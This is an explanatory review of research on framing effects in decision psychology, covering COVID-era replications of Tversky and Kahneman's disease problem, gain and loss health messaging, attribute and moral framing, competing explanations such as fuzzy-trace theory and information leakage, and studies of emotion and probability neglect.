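When Tversky and Kahneman wrote the disease problem, few of their students had ever chosen between public health programmes. By the spring of 2020, people all over the world were following arguments about how many deaths different policies would prevent. If framing effects occur because people aren't interested in an artificial question, the effects should have been weaker by then.

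In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries to COVIDiSTRESS, an online survey that ran from the end of March to the end of May 2020. They found an effect of d = 0.69, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs. They had predicted a larger effect, reasoning that anxious people pay more attention to cues such as wording. Part of the increase seems to come from the two teams using different formulas to convert choices into d. If choices centre on an even split, both results amount to a gap of about 29 or 30 percentage points, so it is safer to conclude only that the pandemic did not reduce the effect.

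Within the survey, people who reported more stress or more concern about the virus showed slightly larger framing effects. The size of the effect also varied between countries, which Many Labs had not detected with its much smaller samples. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly three quarters were women and about a fifth lived in Finland, so the survey gives a poor estimate of the effect in the world's population. Kühberger also cites Im and Chen's analysis of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, but it uses the same survey and should not count as a separate replication.

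Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, got a very different result. He gave a version of the problem to 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020, as part of a large election survey weighted to be nationally representative. Support for the certain option was only about 5 percentage points higher when the question described lives saved than when it described deaths, and the difference was not statistically significant.

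Gaines rewrote the story around the policy debate of the time so that people would treat the choice as serious and familiar. He kept the probabilities and the number 600 but changed much else.

| | Original problem | Version by Gaines |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An unusual disease that has not yet broken out | The coronavirus pandemic |
| Respondent's role | Choosing between two programmes | In charge of pandemic policy for their state |
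| Expected deaths | 600 from the outbreak | 600 a week if the state ends all remaining restrictions |
| Purpose of the options | To combat the disease | To loosen restrictions and help the economy |
| Certain option in the positive version | 200 people are saved | 200 of those 600 people are saved |

The last change, repeating the 600, was an accident, according to Gaines. It makes it easier to see that 400 people are not saved and that the two options have the same average outcome, which could have weakened the positive frame. But most of the discrepancy with the original experiment was in the version with deaths, where the wording of the outcomes had changed less. In 1981, only 22% of people chose 400 certain deaths over the gamble. The people in Gaines's survey were much less willing to gamble with lives that their own policy had put at risk. He reports separate figures for those who knew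 someone who had died of COVID-19, of whom 46% chose the certain deaths, and those who did not, of whom 48% did.

Sampling error alone does not explain the result. A gap of 5 points with a p-value of 0.23 implies a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true effect of 26 points. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor and found that the data were about three times as likely if the wordings made no difference as if they did, which is modest evidence for no difference.

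Inattention may make framing effects smaller in online surveys, since people who do not read the question cannot respond to its wording. *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2021) cites an earlier replication of the disease problem in which people who failed an attention check showed almost no framing effect. But about four in five respondents would have had to ignore the question for inattention to turn a 26-point effect into a 5-point one.

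The seriousness of the subject does not seem to be the reason either. Gaines compares his result with 11 other estimates made during 2020 and reported in six articles. None was as large as the effect in the original experiment, but most were at least as large as the one in Many Labs. Questions about COVID-19 gave much the same results as questions about an unnamed disease. Peyton and colleagues ran the standard problem in five separate weeks between March and July 2020 and judged the replication successful.

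In Gaines's data too, the framing affected the people with most reason to take the question seriously. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 who said that a friend, relative or colleague had died of COVID-19, compared with about 6 points among those who said that nobody close to them had. It was 14 points among people who were losing sleep over the pandemic and slightly negative among the others. These groups are small and the differences could be chance, but the COVIDiSTRESS data also showed slightly larger effects among worried people.

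One unusual result among 12 casts little doubt on the framing effect in the standard problem, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect carries over to any choice with the same numbers. The most plausible explanation is that something in the rewritten question suppressed the effect, such as the respondent's responsibility for the deaths, the trade-off with the economy or the repeated 600. Gaines changed these together, so his experiment can't separate their effects, and he recommends varying the presentation of the numbers more systematically. A politician's choice of words in a real debate would involve at least as many complications.

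### Messages about gains and losses

It makes almost no difference whether a health message tells people what they gain by taking a precaution or what they lose by not taking it. Public health agencies would like to know which to use, and researchers have studied the question a great deal because changing a sentence costs almost nothing.

Meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen from 2008 and 2009, summarised by Kühberger, found that gain or loss wording had an effect of about d = 0.10 on people's engagement with a message and on its persuasiveness. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the more persuaded group would score higher than one from the other group about 53% of the time. Kühberger lists Gallagher and Updegraff's 2012 meta-analysis of health messages among those that found very small and mostly non-significant effects. Later reviews of particular subjects have not found a clearer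 pattern. In a review on sustainable consumer behaviour, positive wording worked better in 12 studies and negative wording in 10. A review of 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer found that loss wording somewhat increased screening and other detection behaviour in the short term but had no effect on attitudes or intentions.

*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest single experiment, which recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020. Everyone read the same four recommendations: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a face covering, and isolate after exposure to the virus. Above the recommendations, some people read that there was "so much to gain" and that they could protect themselves and others by following them. Others read that there was "so much to lose" and that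 they could endanger themselves and others by not following them. The researchers wrote three versions of each message so that the result would not depend on one phrase.

Intentions to follow the recommendations were 0.03 points higher on a seven-point scale after the loss message than after the gain message (d = 0.03), a difference that was not statistically significant. Support for government measures was almost the same after both messages. The share of people who asked for more information was 1.2 percentage points lower after the loss message, which was also not significant. Anxiety was higher after the loss message, averaging 2.58 on a five-point scale compared with 2.30 after the gain message (d = 0.25). That difference was nearly one and a half times as large as the difference between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who had not.

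The result for intentions is limited because people already intended to comply. Their average answer was 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. This does not apply to the policy questions, where opinions varied more and the wording still had almost no effect. People also saw the messages only once, so the experiment does not show what a long campaign would do. As Dorison and colleagues argue, a health agency that expects the same behaviour from either message has a reason to choose the one that frightens people less.

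The paired messages are nearly equivalent, but they are not exact restatements like "200 saved" and "400 die". Sentences about protection and danger imply similar things about the recommendations, but "so much to lose" also suggests that the situation is threatening, which may partly explain the rise in anxiety.

Researchers often cited prospect theory to justify their interest in message framing, but the theory never gave a clear prediction about it. Unlike the disease problem, a health message recommends one action, usually gives no probabilities and leaves the reader to work out what happens if they don't take it. Researchers have to supply the missing information to apply the theory, and different choices lead to different predictions.

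One argument relies on loss aversion. If the loss message makes people see illness as a loss from their present health, and the gain message makes them see protection as an improvement, the loss should carry about twice the weight. Loss wording should then be more persuasive for almost any precaution.

Another argument, based on attitudes to risk, can favour gain wording instead. In an invented example calculated with the 1992 formulas, a precaution causes 10 units of inconvenience and removes a 50% chance of losing 20. When everything is worded as losses, the certain loss of 10 is worth −17.1 and the gamble −14.3, so the formulas predict that people will skip the precaution. When the outcomes are worded as gains, starting from a state in which the 20 is already lost, the precaution becomes a certain gain of 10, worth 7.6, and going without it becomes a 50% chance of gaining 20, worth 5.9,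 so people should take the precaution.

If the danger is instead a 5% chance of losing 200, the theory predicts that people will take the precaution under either wording, because they overweight the small chance of a large loss. Prospect theory can therefore favour loss wording, gain wording or neither, depending on the reference points and the probabilities. Kühberger notes that psychologists later added ideas about people's goals, according to which some readers care more about safety and others more about achievement. This could explain why the same message persuades one person and not another, but it also gives researchers another way to explain any result they get. So the failure of message framing is not strong evidence against prospect theory, and the success of the disease problem was never a good reason to expect message framing to work.

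### Attribute, moral and political framing

In its basic form, attribute framing describes the same thing in equivalent ways, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat. It involves no choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so prospect theory does not explain it. The usual explanation is that a positive word brings other positive things to mind. Kühberger considers the effect reliable but says he knows of no meta-analysis that gives an overall picture of its size. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, does cover attribute framing, along with risky-choice and goal framing, but its 51 studies all date from 1997 to 2003.

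The best available figures concern food. Kühberger describes a 2021 meta-analysis of 76 effects from 25 studies, which found that positive wording had an average advantage of d = 0.47. The effect was 0.82 on attitudes to the food but only 0.05 on intentions, so people may rate a product more favourably because of its label and still be no more inclined to buy it. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product as well as read about it, perhaps because they then have better information than the label.

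The results for the vaccine leaflets are closer to this weak effect on intentions than to the strong effect on attitudes. In the experiment with 3,861 Chinese parents, switching between exactly equivalent wordings of a tiny risk barely changed their intention to vaccinate a child. A wording that changes people's opinions of an unfamiliar product may not change their decisions about their own children.

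Framing also seems to affect moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles with 49,564 participants. It included only experiments in which the positive and negative versions had the same expected value, and it excluded decisions that affected only the person choosing. In experiments where each person saw one version, the average effect was d = 0.50.

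Much of this evidence comes from the disease problem, which counts as a moral judgement because it involves choosing a programme that determines who lives or dies. Of the 243 effect sizes in the comparison of scenarios, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions of it. The rest included versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. People were more willing to do so when the description was about saving lives than when it was about killing. The average effect size without the original disease problem was 0.46, but that figure still includes the 91 from modified versions. There is much less evidence that framing affects moral judgement in general than the total of 109 articles would suggest.

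McDonald and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Few small studies reported weak effects, and many results only just reached statistical significance. The average effect fell from 0.50 to 0.22 when they used a statistical method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing. The correction probably goes too far for the disease problem itself, because 0.22 is well below the Many Labs result of 0.60, which publication bias cannot have inflated. The less common moral scenarios have not been replicated on the scale of Many Labs, and 0.22 may be closer to the true effect for them.

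Equivalent wordings of a political survey question can produce very different answers. Klein and colleagues repeated a 1941 experiment that asked some people whether their country should allow speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but in the original survey 62% would not allow such speeches and only 46% would forbid them. The replication found an effect of d = 1.96, three times the original and much larger than the effect in the disease problem. The effect varied considerably between samples but was significant in 97% of them.

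Most political framing experiments use emphasis frames instead. Even a change of label can shift the emphasis. In 12 of their 13 weekly surveys, Peyton and colleagues successfully replicated an experiment comparing support for spending on "welfare" with support for aid to the poor. The two terms overlap, but "welfare" brings particular programmes and arguments to mind, so the result is weak evidence against description invariance.

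*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when people encountered competing frames, as they often would during a political campaign. A speaker who presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act may change the opinions of people who hear nothing else, but will have much less influence on people who also hear the aid described as a spending problem.

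## Why does wording matter, and is it a mistake to respond to it?

Replications of the disease problem show that the wording changes people's choices, but they don't show why. In prospect theory, the wording changes choices by shifting people's reference point. People might instead take the two versions to mean different things, or compare the options too roughly to notice that they are equivalent. Which explanation is right matters for judging the people as well as the theory, because someone with good reason to read two descriptions differently isn't wrong to respond to them differently.

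### "At least 200 people will be saved"

The psychologist David Mandel argued that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. People often use numbers this way in ordinary speech. Someone who says "I have £10" when a friend needs £10 for a taxi may well have £12. On this reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble, because it saves 200 people and perhaps more, while the gamble still saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" would mean 400 or more, which makes the certain programme worse than the gamble. People who choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second would be choosing the better option each time.

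The problem includes an instruction to treat the estimates as exact, which counts against this reading, but readers may not apply it to every number. Mandel tested his idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of people chose the certain programme when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

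*Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson on their blog Data Colada, reports a repeat of the test with about 98 people in each group. The framing effect was strong even with the word "exactly". Mandel had put more emphasis on ratings of how strongly people preferred one programme, and his result on that measure did not replicate either. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been using "exactly" when he ran the experiment in his classes. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication, but said that the 150 words he had been offered for a reply were far too few, and posted a longer one on his own website.

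Another of Mandel's experiments gives his idea better support. He asked people how they understood the numbers, and the usual framing effect appeared among those who read them as minimums but not among those who read them as exact. Since people arrived at these readings themselves, the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read the question.

Later experiments in German, which Walch describes, again found a framing effect with the equivalent of "exactly". The German for "at most" reversed the effect, but the German for "up to" did not. Both phrases set a maximum, so they should have the same effect if readers care only about which numbers a sentence allows. A likely reason for the difference is that "at most 200" sounds disappointing, while "up to 200" sounds promising.

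McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, where similar reversals occur. Few people would take a sure gain of $500 to mean $500 or more. The reading may therefore contribute to the effect in the disease problem, but it can't be the general explanation. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the reading would make people's choices rational even where it applies.

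### Some people or no one

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, explains the effect without curves for value or probability. It proposes that people store the exact numbers but prefer to decide by the gist, the simplest meaning that separates the options. In the lives-saved version, the gist of the certain programme is that some people will be saved, while the gist of the gamble is that either some people will be saved or no one will. Saving some people is better than saving no one, so people choose certainty. In the version with deaths, some people will die under the certain programme, while under the gamble either some will die or no one will. The possibility that no one will die makes the gamble more attractive.

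Experimenters can test fuzzy-trace theory against prospect theory by deleting part of the gamble's description, a procedure called truncation. Suppose they delete the two-thirds chance that no one will be saved. Prospect theory predicts that the framing effect will stay the same, because that outcome adds nothing to the gamble's score. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because both options now amount to "some people will be saved". If they instead keep only the chance that no one will be saved, both theories predict a larger effect.

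Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, using four stories about environmental and health risks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated it with 1,119 people in China. The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble.

| What the gamble's description mentions | 2010, positive wording | 2010, negative wording | 2021, positive wording | 2021, negative wording |
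|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the chance that all are saved (or lost) | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the chance that none are saved (or lost) | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

In both studies the effect disappeared when the description left out the chance of "none", and grew when the description mentioned only that chance. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with probabilities of 25%, 47% and 72%. This pattern is a serious problem for prospect theory, at least if people take the shortened descriptions at face value.

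In a third experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how good the gamble was. The certain option saved the health of 10 children, while the gamble offered a 25% chance of saving all 32, 40 or 48, an average of 8, 10 or 12. When both outcomes were described positively, 44%, 49% and 50% of participants chose the gamble, and the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers take this as a sign that people use simplified meanings rather than exact numbers.

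But the same experiment also poses a problem for fuzzy-trace theory. According to the theory, people compare options more precisely when the gist does not separate them. The gist does not separate them when the description leaves out the chance of "none", so a better gamble should then attract more people. Yet raising the gamble's average from 8 children to 12 increased its support only from 56% to 60%, even though the same people saw all three versions.

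Truncation also does not distinguish fuzzy-trace theory from some of its rivals. Deleting half of the gamble's description leaves it as incomplete as the description of the certain programme. If "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, then "a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved" can mean at least a one-third chance, and the two ambiguities offset each other. Under another rival, Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account, people compare how positive the descriptions are. "200 people will be saved" is good news and the full gamble is mixed news, but without its bad half the gamble is good news too. All three accounts therefore predict that the effect will disappear.

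All three also predict no effect when both options are fully described, but *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* still found one. With full descriptions, support for the gamble rose from 25.0% with positive wording to 34.9% with negative wording, compared with a rise from 23.8% to 47.5% with the standard descriptions.

DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". He scored "200 people will be saved" at +1 and "no people will be saved" at −1, and estimated from the data that "400 people will not be saved" should score about −0.23. The fully described certain programme then scores about +0.39, the average of +1 and −0.23, while the full gamble averages zero. The signs reverse when the wording is about deaths. This predicts a framing effect about 0.39 times the standard one, close to the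 observed ratio of 10 points to 24. DeKay had not planned this version of the account in advance, and he fitted the −0.23 to the data, which makes the close match less impressive. Still, using the same number also removed the unexplained effect in the two earlier samples he had collected with Dou.

People may also differ in how they make these choices. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) compared formal models based on prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory and dual-process theories, which distinguish quick intuition from slower reasoning. They also tested a hybrid model, which fitted most people. Reyna (2023), in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, welcomed the comparison and listed surprising results that fuzzy-trace theory had predicted, including truncation effects and the emergence of framing biases as children develop. The second result is hard to reconcile with the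 idea that these biases come from poor arithmetic. A hybrid can fit many people because it borrows from several theories, so its success doesn't show that each part corresponds to a separate process in the mind.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two statements can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. If doctors tend to mention the death rate when a treatment is worse than the alternatives, a patient who hears "15% die" has some reason to think less of the treatment than a patient who hears "85% survive".

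Speakers do choose their words in this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then put a "half-empty" or "half-full" cup at the edge of the table. Those told to put out a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full. In another experiment, people describing a research team to a manager were more likely to mention the number of successful projects if the team was strong than if it was weak. An earlier study had found that people gave a larger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie's result makes this look less like a mistake, since the positive wording is a sign of a good team.

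McKenzie and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Leong and others that tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. One group read that a basketball player had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and those who read "made" valued him more highly. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. Each member of a third group saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, and an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inference was enough to produce the effect, even though everyone in the third group read the same record.

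In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller framing effect when judging the player. They showed the usual effect when judging a medical treatment. Together, these experiments make information leakage the best-supported explanation of attribute framing.

This explanation does not yet cover the disease problem, which describes both programmes in the same terms. A speaker who talks about lives saved may sound hopeful, but that is no reason to prefer the certain programme to the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not established such a link for risky choices.

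How much people can learn from a speaker's wording also depends on the speaker's motives. If every butcher labels beef by its lean percentage because that sells better, shoppers can't tell from the choice of "lean" over "fat" how one packet compares with the others. A shopper who still thinks better of the beef because of the wording is applying a rule that works in ordinary conversation but not here.

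### Mistakes in valuing complicated options

The explanations so far concern how people interpret the wording. Oprea raises a different possibility, that people struggle to work out what complicated options are worth. His evidence comes from comparing lotteries with riskless mirrors, which pay a lottery's average value for certain.

When the amounts were all gains or all losses, people's errors with the mirrors were on average 97% as large as their deviations from expected value with the lotteries. The figure for loss aversion was 80%. Oprea classified 82% of people as showing the prospect-theory pattern without any risk, and 59% as showing it no more strongly when there was risk. Just 14% showed it only with lotteries.

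Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion about the task. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn explains how careless answers could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random will usually put 10% of $25 above its true value of $2.50, because most of the scale lies above that point, and 90% of $25 below its true value of $22.50, because most of the scale lies below it. Even among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, 12.4% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, a higher rate than in any of the earlier studies the critics examined. However, the typical person who made no comprehension errors valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

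In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) reports that about three quarters of these people's errors with the mirrors were in the direction of prospect theory. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and people made fewer mistakes as they went through them. But the lopsided errors do not settle the dispute, because the careless answers Simonsohn describes would lean the same way.

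Choices between two options avoid this problem because random answers move the result towards an even split. Such tests have given conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences.

The disease problem is also a choice between two options, so careless answers would only weaken its framing effect. Oprea's mirrors also don't explain both halves of the reversal. People overvalue the mirror of a 25% chance of a gain. The same error with a one-third chance of saving 600 people would make the gamble more attractive, but most people reject it in the lives-saved version. Complexity is a more plausible explanation for why people gamble in the version with deaths.

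In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory with complexity. He sees prospect theory as a description of behaviour and his experiments as evidence about what it describes. Even so, a pattern that is clearly a mistake when there is no risk need not be a mistake when there is. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared this way of finding mistakes with two others: looking for specific misconceptions and asking people how confident they are. The three methods identified different risky choices as improvable.

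### Is responding to the wording irrational?

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, because it would have to both include framing effects and forbid them. They also appealed to people's own wishes. In 1984 they wrote that people who saw their own conflicting answers were usually puzzled, and still wanted to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, but also wanted to be consistent. Those wishes matter because Tversky and Kahneman left it to the person choosing to judge whether two descriptions were of the same problem.

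Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments from 1993 by Deborah Frisch. She asked people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem inconsistently whether the versions should be treated alike, and 69% said yes in one experiment and 47% in the other.

McKenzie and colleagues also report new experiments, in which people who had answered inconsistently rated how reasonable it was to do so. Their average rating was 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and reading arguments for and against invariance barely changed their view. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and another team, using a different method, got quite different results. By their own judgement, many of these people did not make a mistake, though they could be wrong about what is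 reasonable.

McKenzie and colleagues object mainly that invariance assumes people have complete preferences, meaning that they prefer one of any two options or value both exactly equally. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Similarly, a person may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and taking a chance on saving all 600. If they valued the two programmes exactly equally, they would choose the certain one if it saved one more person, but they may still be undecided. They can therefore choose either programme, and choose differently under another wording, without going against their own values.

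This defends the choices, but it doesn't explain why mentioning deaths makes people more likely to gamble. Even if people with unsettled preferences make no error, whoever writes the question still has considerable influence over them.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that responding to frames can be part of reasoning well. He argues in *Frame It Again* that "the easy cases have received too much attention", and that frames are more clearly valuable in hard decisions where a person's values conflict. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this conflict with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Leaving would serve his country but abandon his mother. If he thinks about leaving in each of these ways and feels differently each time, he understands his situation better than someone who sees only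 one side.

That argument works well for emphasis framing, because "serving my country" and "abandoning my mother" are different reasons, and both are real. It is much weaker for equivalence framing. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, note that he does not use it to explain simple risky-choice effects. They suggest that one description might draw attention to guaranteeing that some people survive and another to giving everyone a chance. But anyone who subtracts 200 from 600 can see both goals in either version. After that, a change in wording gives them no new reason to change programmes. If doing the subtraction would change a reader's choice, they had missed something relevant.

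Both sides compare framing effects to visual illusions. Kahneman and Tversky used the comparison to explain why the effects persist even when people know about them. McKenzie and colleagues use it differently, citing a drawing in which two identical tabletops seem to have different shapes. People misjudge the drawing because they use depth cues that work well for real tables, so McKenzie and colleagues conclude that an error in the laboratory need not mean poor judgement elsewhere. Kühberger similarly sees framing effects as a sign of adaptive processes and not simply of irrationality. The comparison is convincing for attribute framing, where experiments have identified the useful habit behind the effect, but researchers have yet to find an equivalent habit for risky choices.

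Framing can also lead to choices that vague preferences and leaked information don't justify. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, most people chose a combination that left them $10 worse off than another available combination, whether they won or lost. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error, but doubt that similar errors are common outside the laboratory, because the experimenters had to set the amounts precisely to produce it. Smaller inconsistencies could still be costly for an investor or insurer who makes many risky decisions one at a time and bears the combined result.

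## Do frightening outcomes make people ignore small probabilities?

Frightening outcomes seem to make many people less sensitive to probability, but the effect is weaker than the original experiment suggested, and some people don't show it at all. In prospect theory, a 5% chance gets the same decision weight whether the outcome is a small fine or two nights of fever. Some psychologists doubt this and argue that a frightening outcome can take up so much attention that a 1% chance of it counts almost as much as a 99% chance, but there is little evidence for an effect that extreme.

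### Shocks, fines and kisses

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the shape of the weighting curve depends on how strongly people feel about the outcome. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine a study with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to state the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined a chance of losing $20. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median prices:

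| Chance of the bad outcome | Price to avoid losing $20 | Price to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a likely fine as an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a likely shock as an unlikely one.

Rottenstreich and Hsee chose the size of the fine by asking people in a pilot study what they would pay to avoid the shock. If avoiding a certain shock is worth about $20, dividing the price people would pay at each probability by 20 gives a rough decision weight. For the fine, the weight is 0.05 at 1% and 0.90 at 99%, close to the 0.04 and 0.95 that the 1992 formula gives for losses. For the shock, the weight rises from 0 to 0.35 in the first percentage point, reaches only 0.50 by 99%, and must then rise to 1 in the last percentage point. The 1992 formula can't produce this pattern, because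 it gives a 1% chance a weight of at most about 0.12, whatever the value of its parameter.

In another experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss. When each had only a 1% chance, 70% did. Within each group, the two options had the same probability, so a single weighting curve would reduce both values by the same factor and leave the preference unchanged. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that a small chance of a kiss keeps more of its value than a small chance of cash. But each group had only 20 people, so the percentages represent 7 and 14 people choosing the kiss.

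The kiss result did not replicate in Many Labs 2, the 2018 successor to the project that had retested the disease problem. The study gave the choice to 7,218 people. When the kiss had a 1% chance, 47% chose it, compared with 51% when it was certain. This was a small difference in the opposite direction to the original (d = −0.08, compared with 0.74). Preferences were split almost evenly, so there was room for a larger effect to appear. The replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists this as the paper's only replication and records it as a failure. Many Labs 2 did not retest the shock prices, and fear may work differently from hope. But the shock result is not enough to rely on alone, because it comes from the same paper and from imagined payments.

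### Feeling, neglect and vividness

The "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues also published in 2001, might explain why probability loses its influence. Fear responds to a mental picture of the outcome, and people picture a shock in much the same way whether its chance is 5% or 50%. According to the hypothesis, people often follow their fear when it conflicts with their calculations.

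There is good evidence that fear of a bad outcome depends little on its probability. In experiments where people waited through a countdown to a possible shock, they became more aroused if the shock was going to be stronger, but its stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. It is harder to establish that people also ignore probability when they make choices. Sunstein describes a study in which the highest prices people said they would pay for risky investments varied with the probabilities of gains and losses, but their reported worry hardly did. Evidently, people can be about equally worried by two risky investments and still be willing to pay different amounts for them.

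Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" to describe people's choices and the public's demands for protection. He argues that when a harm arouses strong emotion, even large differences in its probability matter surprisingly little. A person who neglects probability may know that the chance of harm is one in a million and still want the government to remove the danger at almost any cost.

To test the idea, Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a repeat at Harvard. The average amounts were:

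| | Plain description, 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain description, 1 in 100,000 | Gruesome description, 1 in 1,000,000 | Gruesome description, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $71 | $194 | $133 | $241 |
| Harvard | $59 | $241 | $211 | $250 |

In Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two increases were almost the same in dollars ($123 and $108). The Harvard results look more like probability neglect, but one of the groups had only 13 students.

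Even with the plain description, payment rose far less than tenfold. People respond weakly to differences between tiny probabilities whether or not they are frightened. In one insurance study that Sunstein cites, people would pay the same average premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in ten million. Most people have no experience from which to judge how much worse the first is than the last. So fear may have nothing to do with why someone would pay the same to remove two remote dangers with different probabilities.

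Better evidence comes from comparing how people respond to the same change in probability for two hazards. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe such a comparison between radiation from nuclear waste and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. People responded to differences in the probability of harm from radon, but they reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. The researchers measured perceived threat and intentions to act, so the result is not evidence about decision weights. People also have a reason to object more strongly to a danger that a company imposes on them than to an equally deadly one from the soil.

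People can also give small probabilities too little weight. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Sunstein suggests that people sort many dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and respond to the category.

In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman proposed instead that any vivid picture of an outcome, emotional or not, reduces the influence of its probability. One of his examples was a sum of money in a large blue envelope, which is easier to imagine than the money alone. On this view, people overweight the rare events that they picture clearly and tend to ignore the rest. He was responding to Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov, who had argued that money is the unusual case. People can multiply an amount of money by a probability because both are numbers, but they can't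 do the same with an outcome such as a kiss.

### Do people distort the probability or ignore it?

In Rottenstreich and Hsee's account, emotion only changes the shape of the probability weighting curve, so people should still combine outcomes with probabilities. In Sunstein's, people neglect probability, so they should compare only the outcomes and choose the less awful one.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, and between matching pairs of money losses based on their own prices. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might be asked to choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs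 and a 10% chance of losing 25. The average losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities would choose the 10% risk in both cases. Someone who follows the minimax rule, which ignores probability and avoids the worst outcome, would choose the 15% risk in both.

If the prices captured everything that mattered, the students should have made the same choice in both versions. Participants reversed 46% of their choices in the first experiment, 43% in a repeat with 96 people, and 37% in an experiment with pleasant outcomes, such as a sea view or a massage on holiday.

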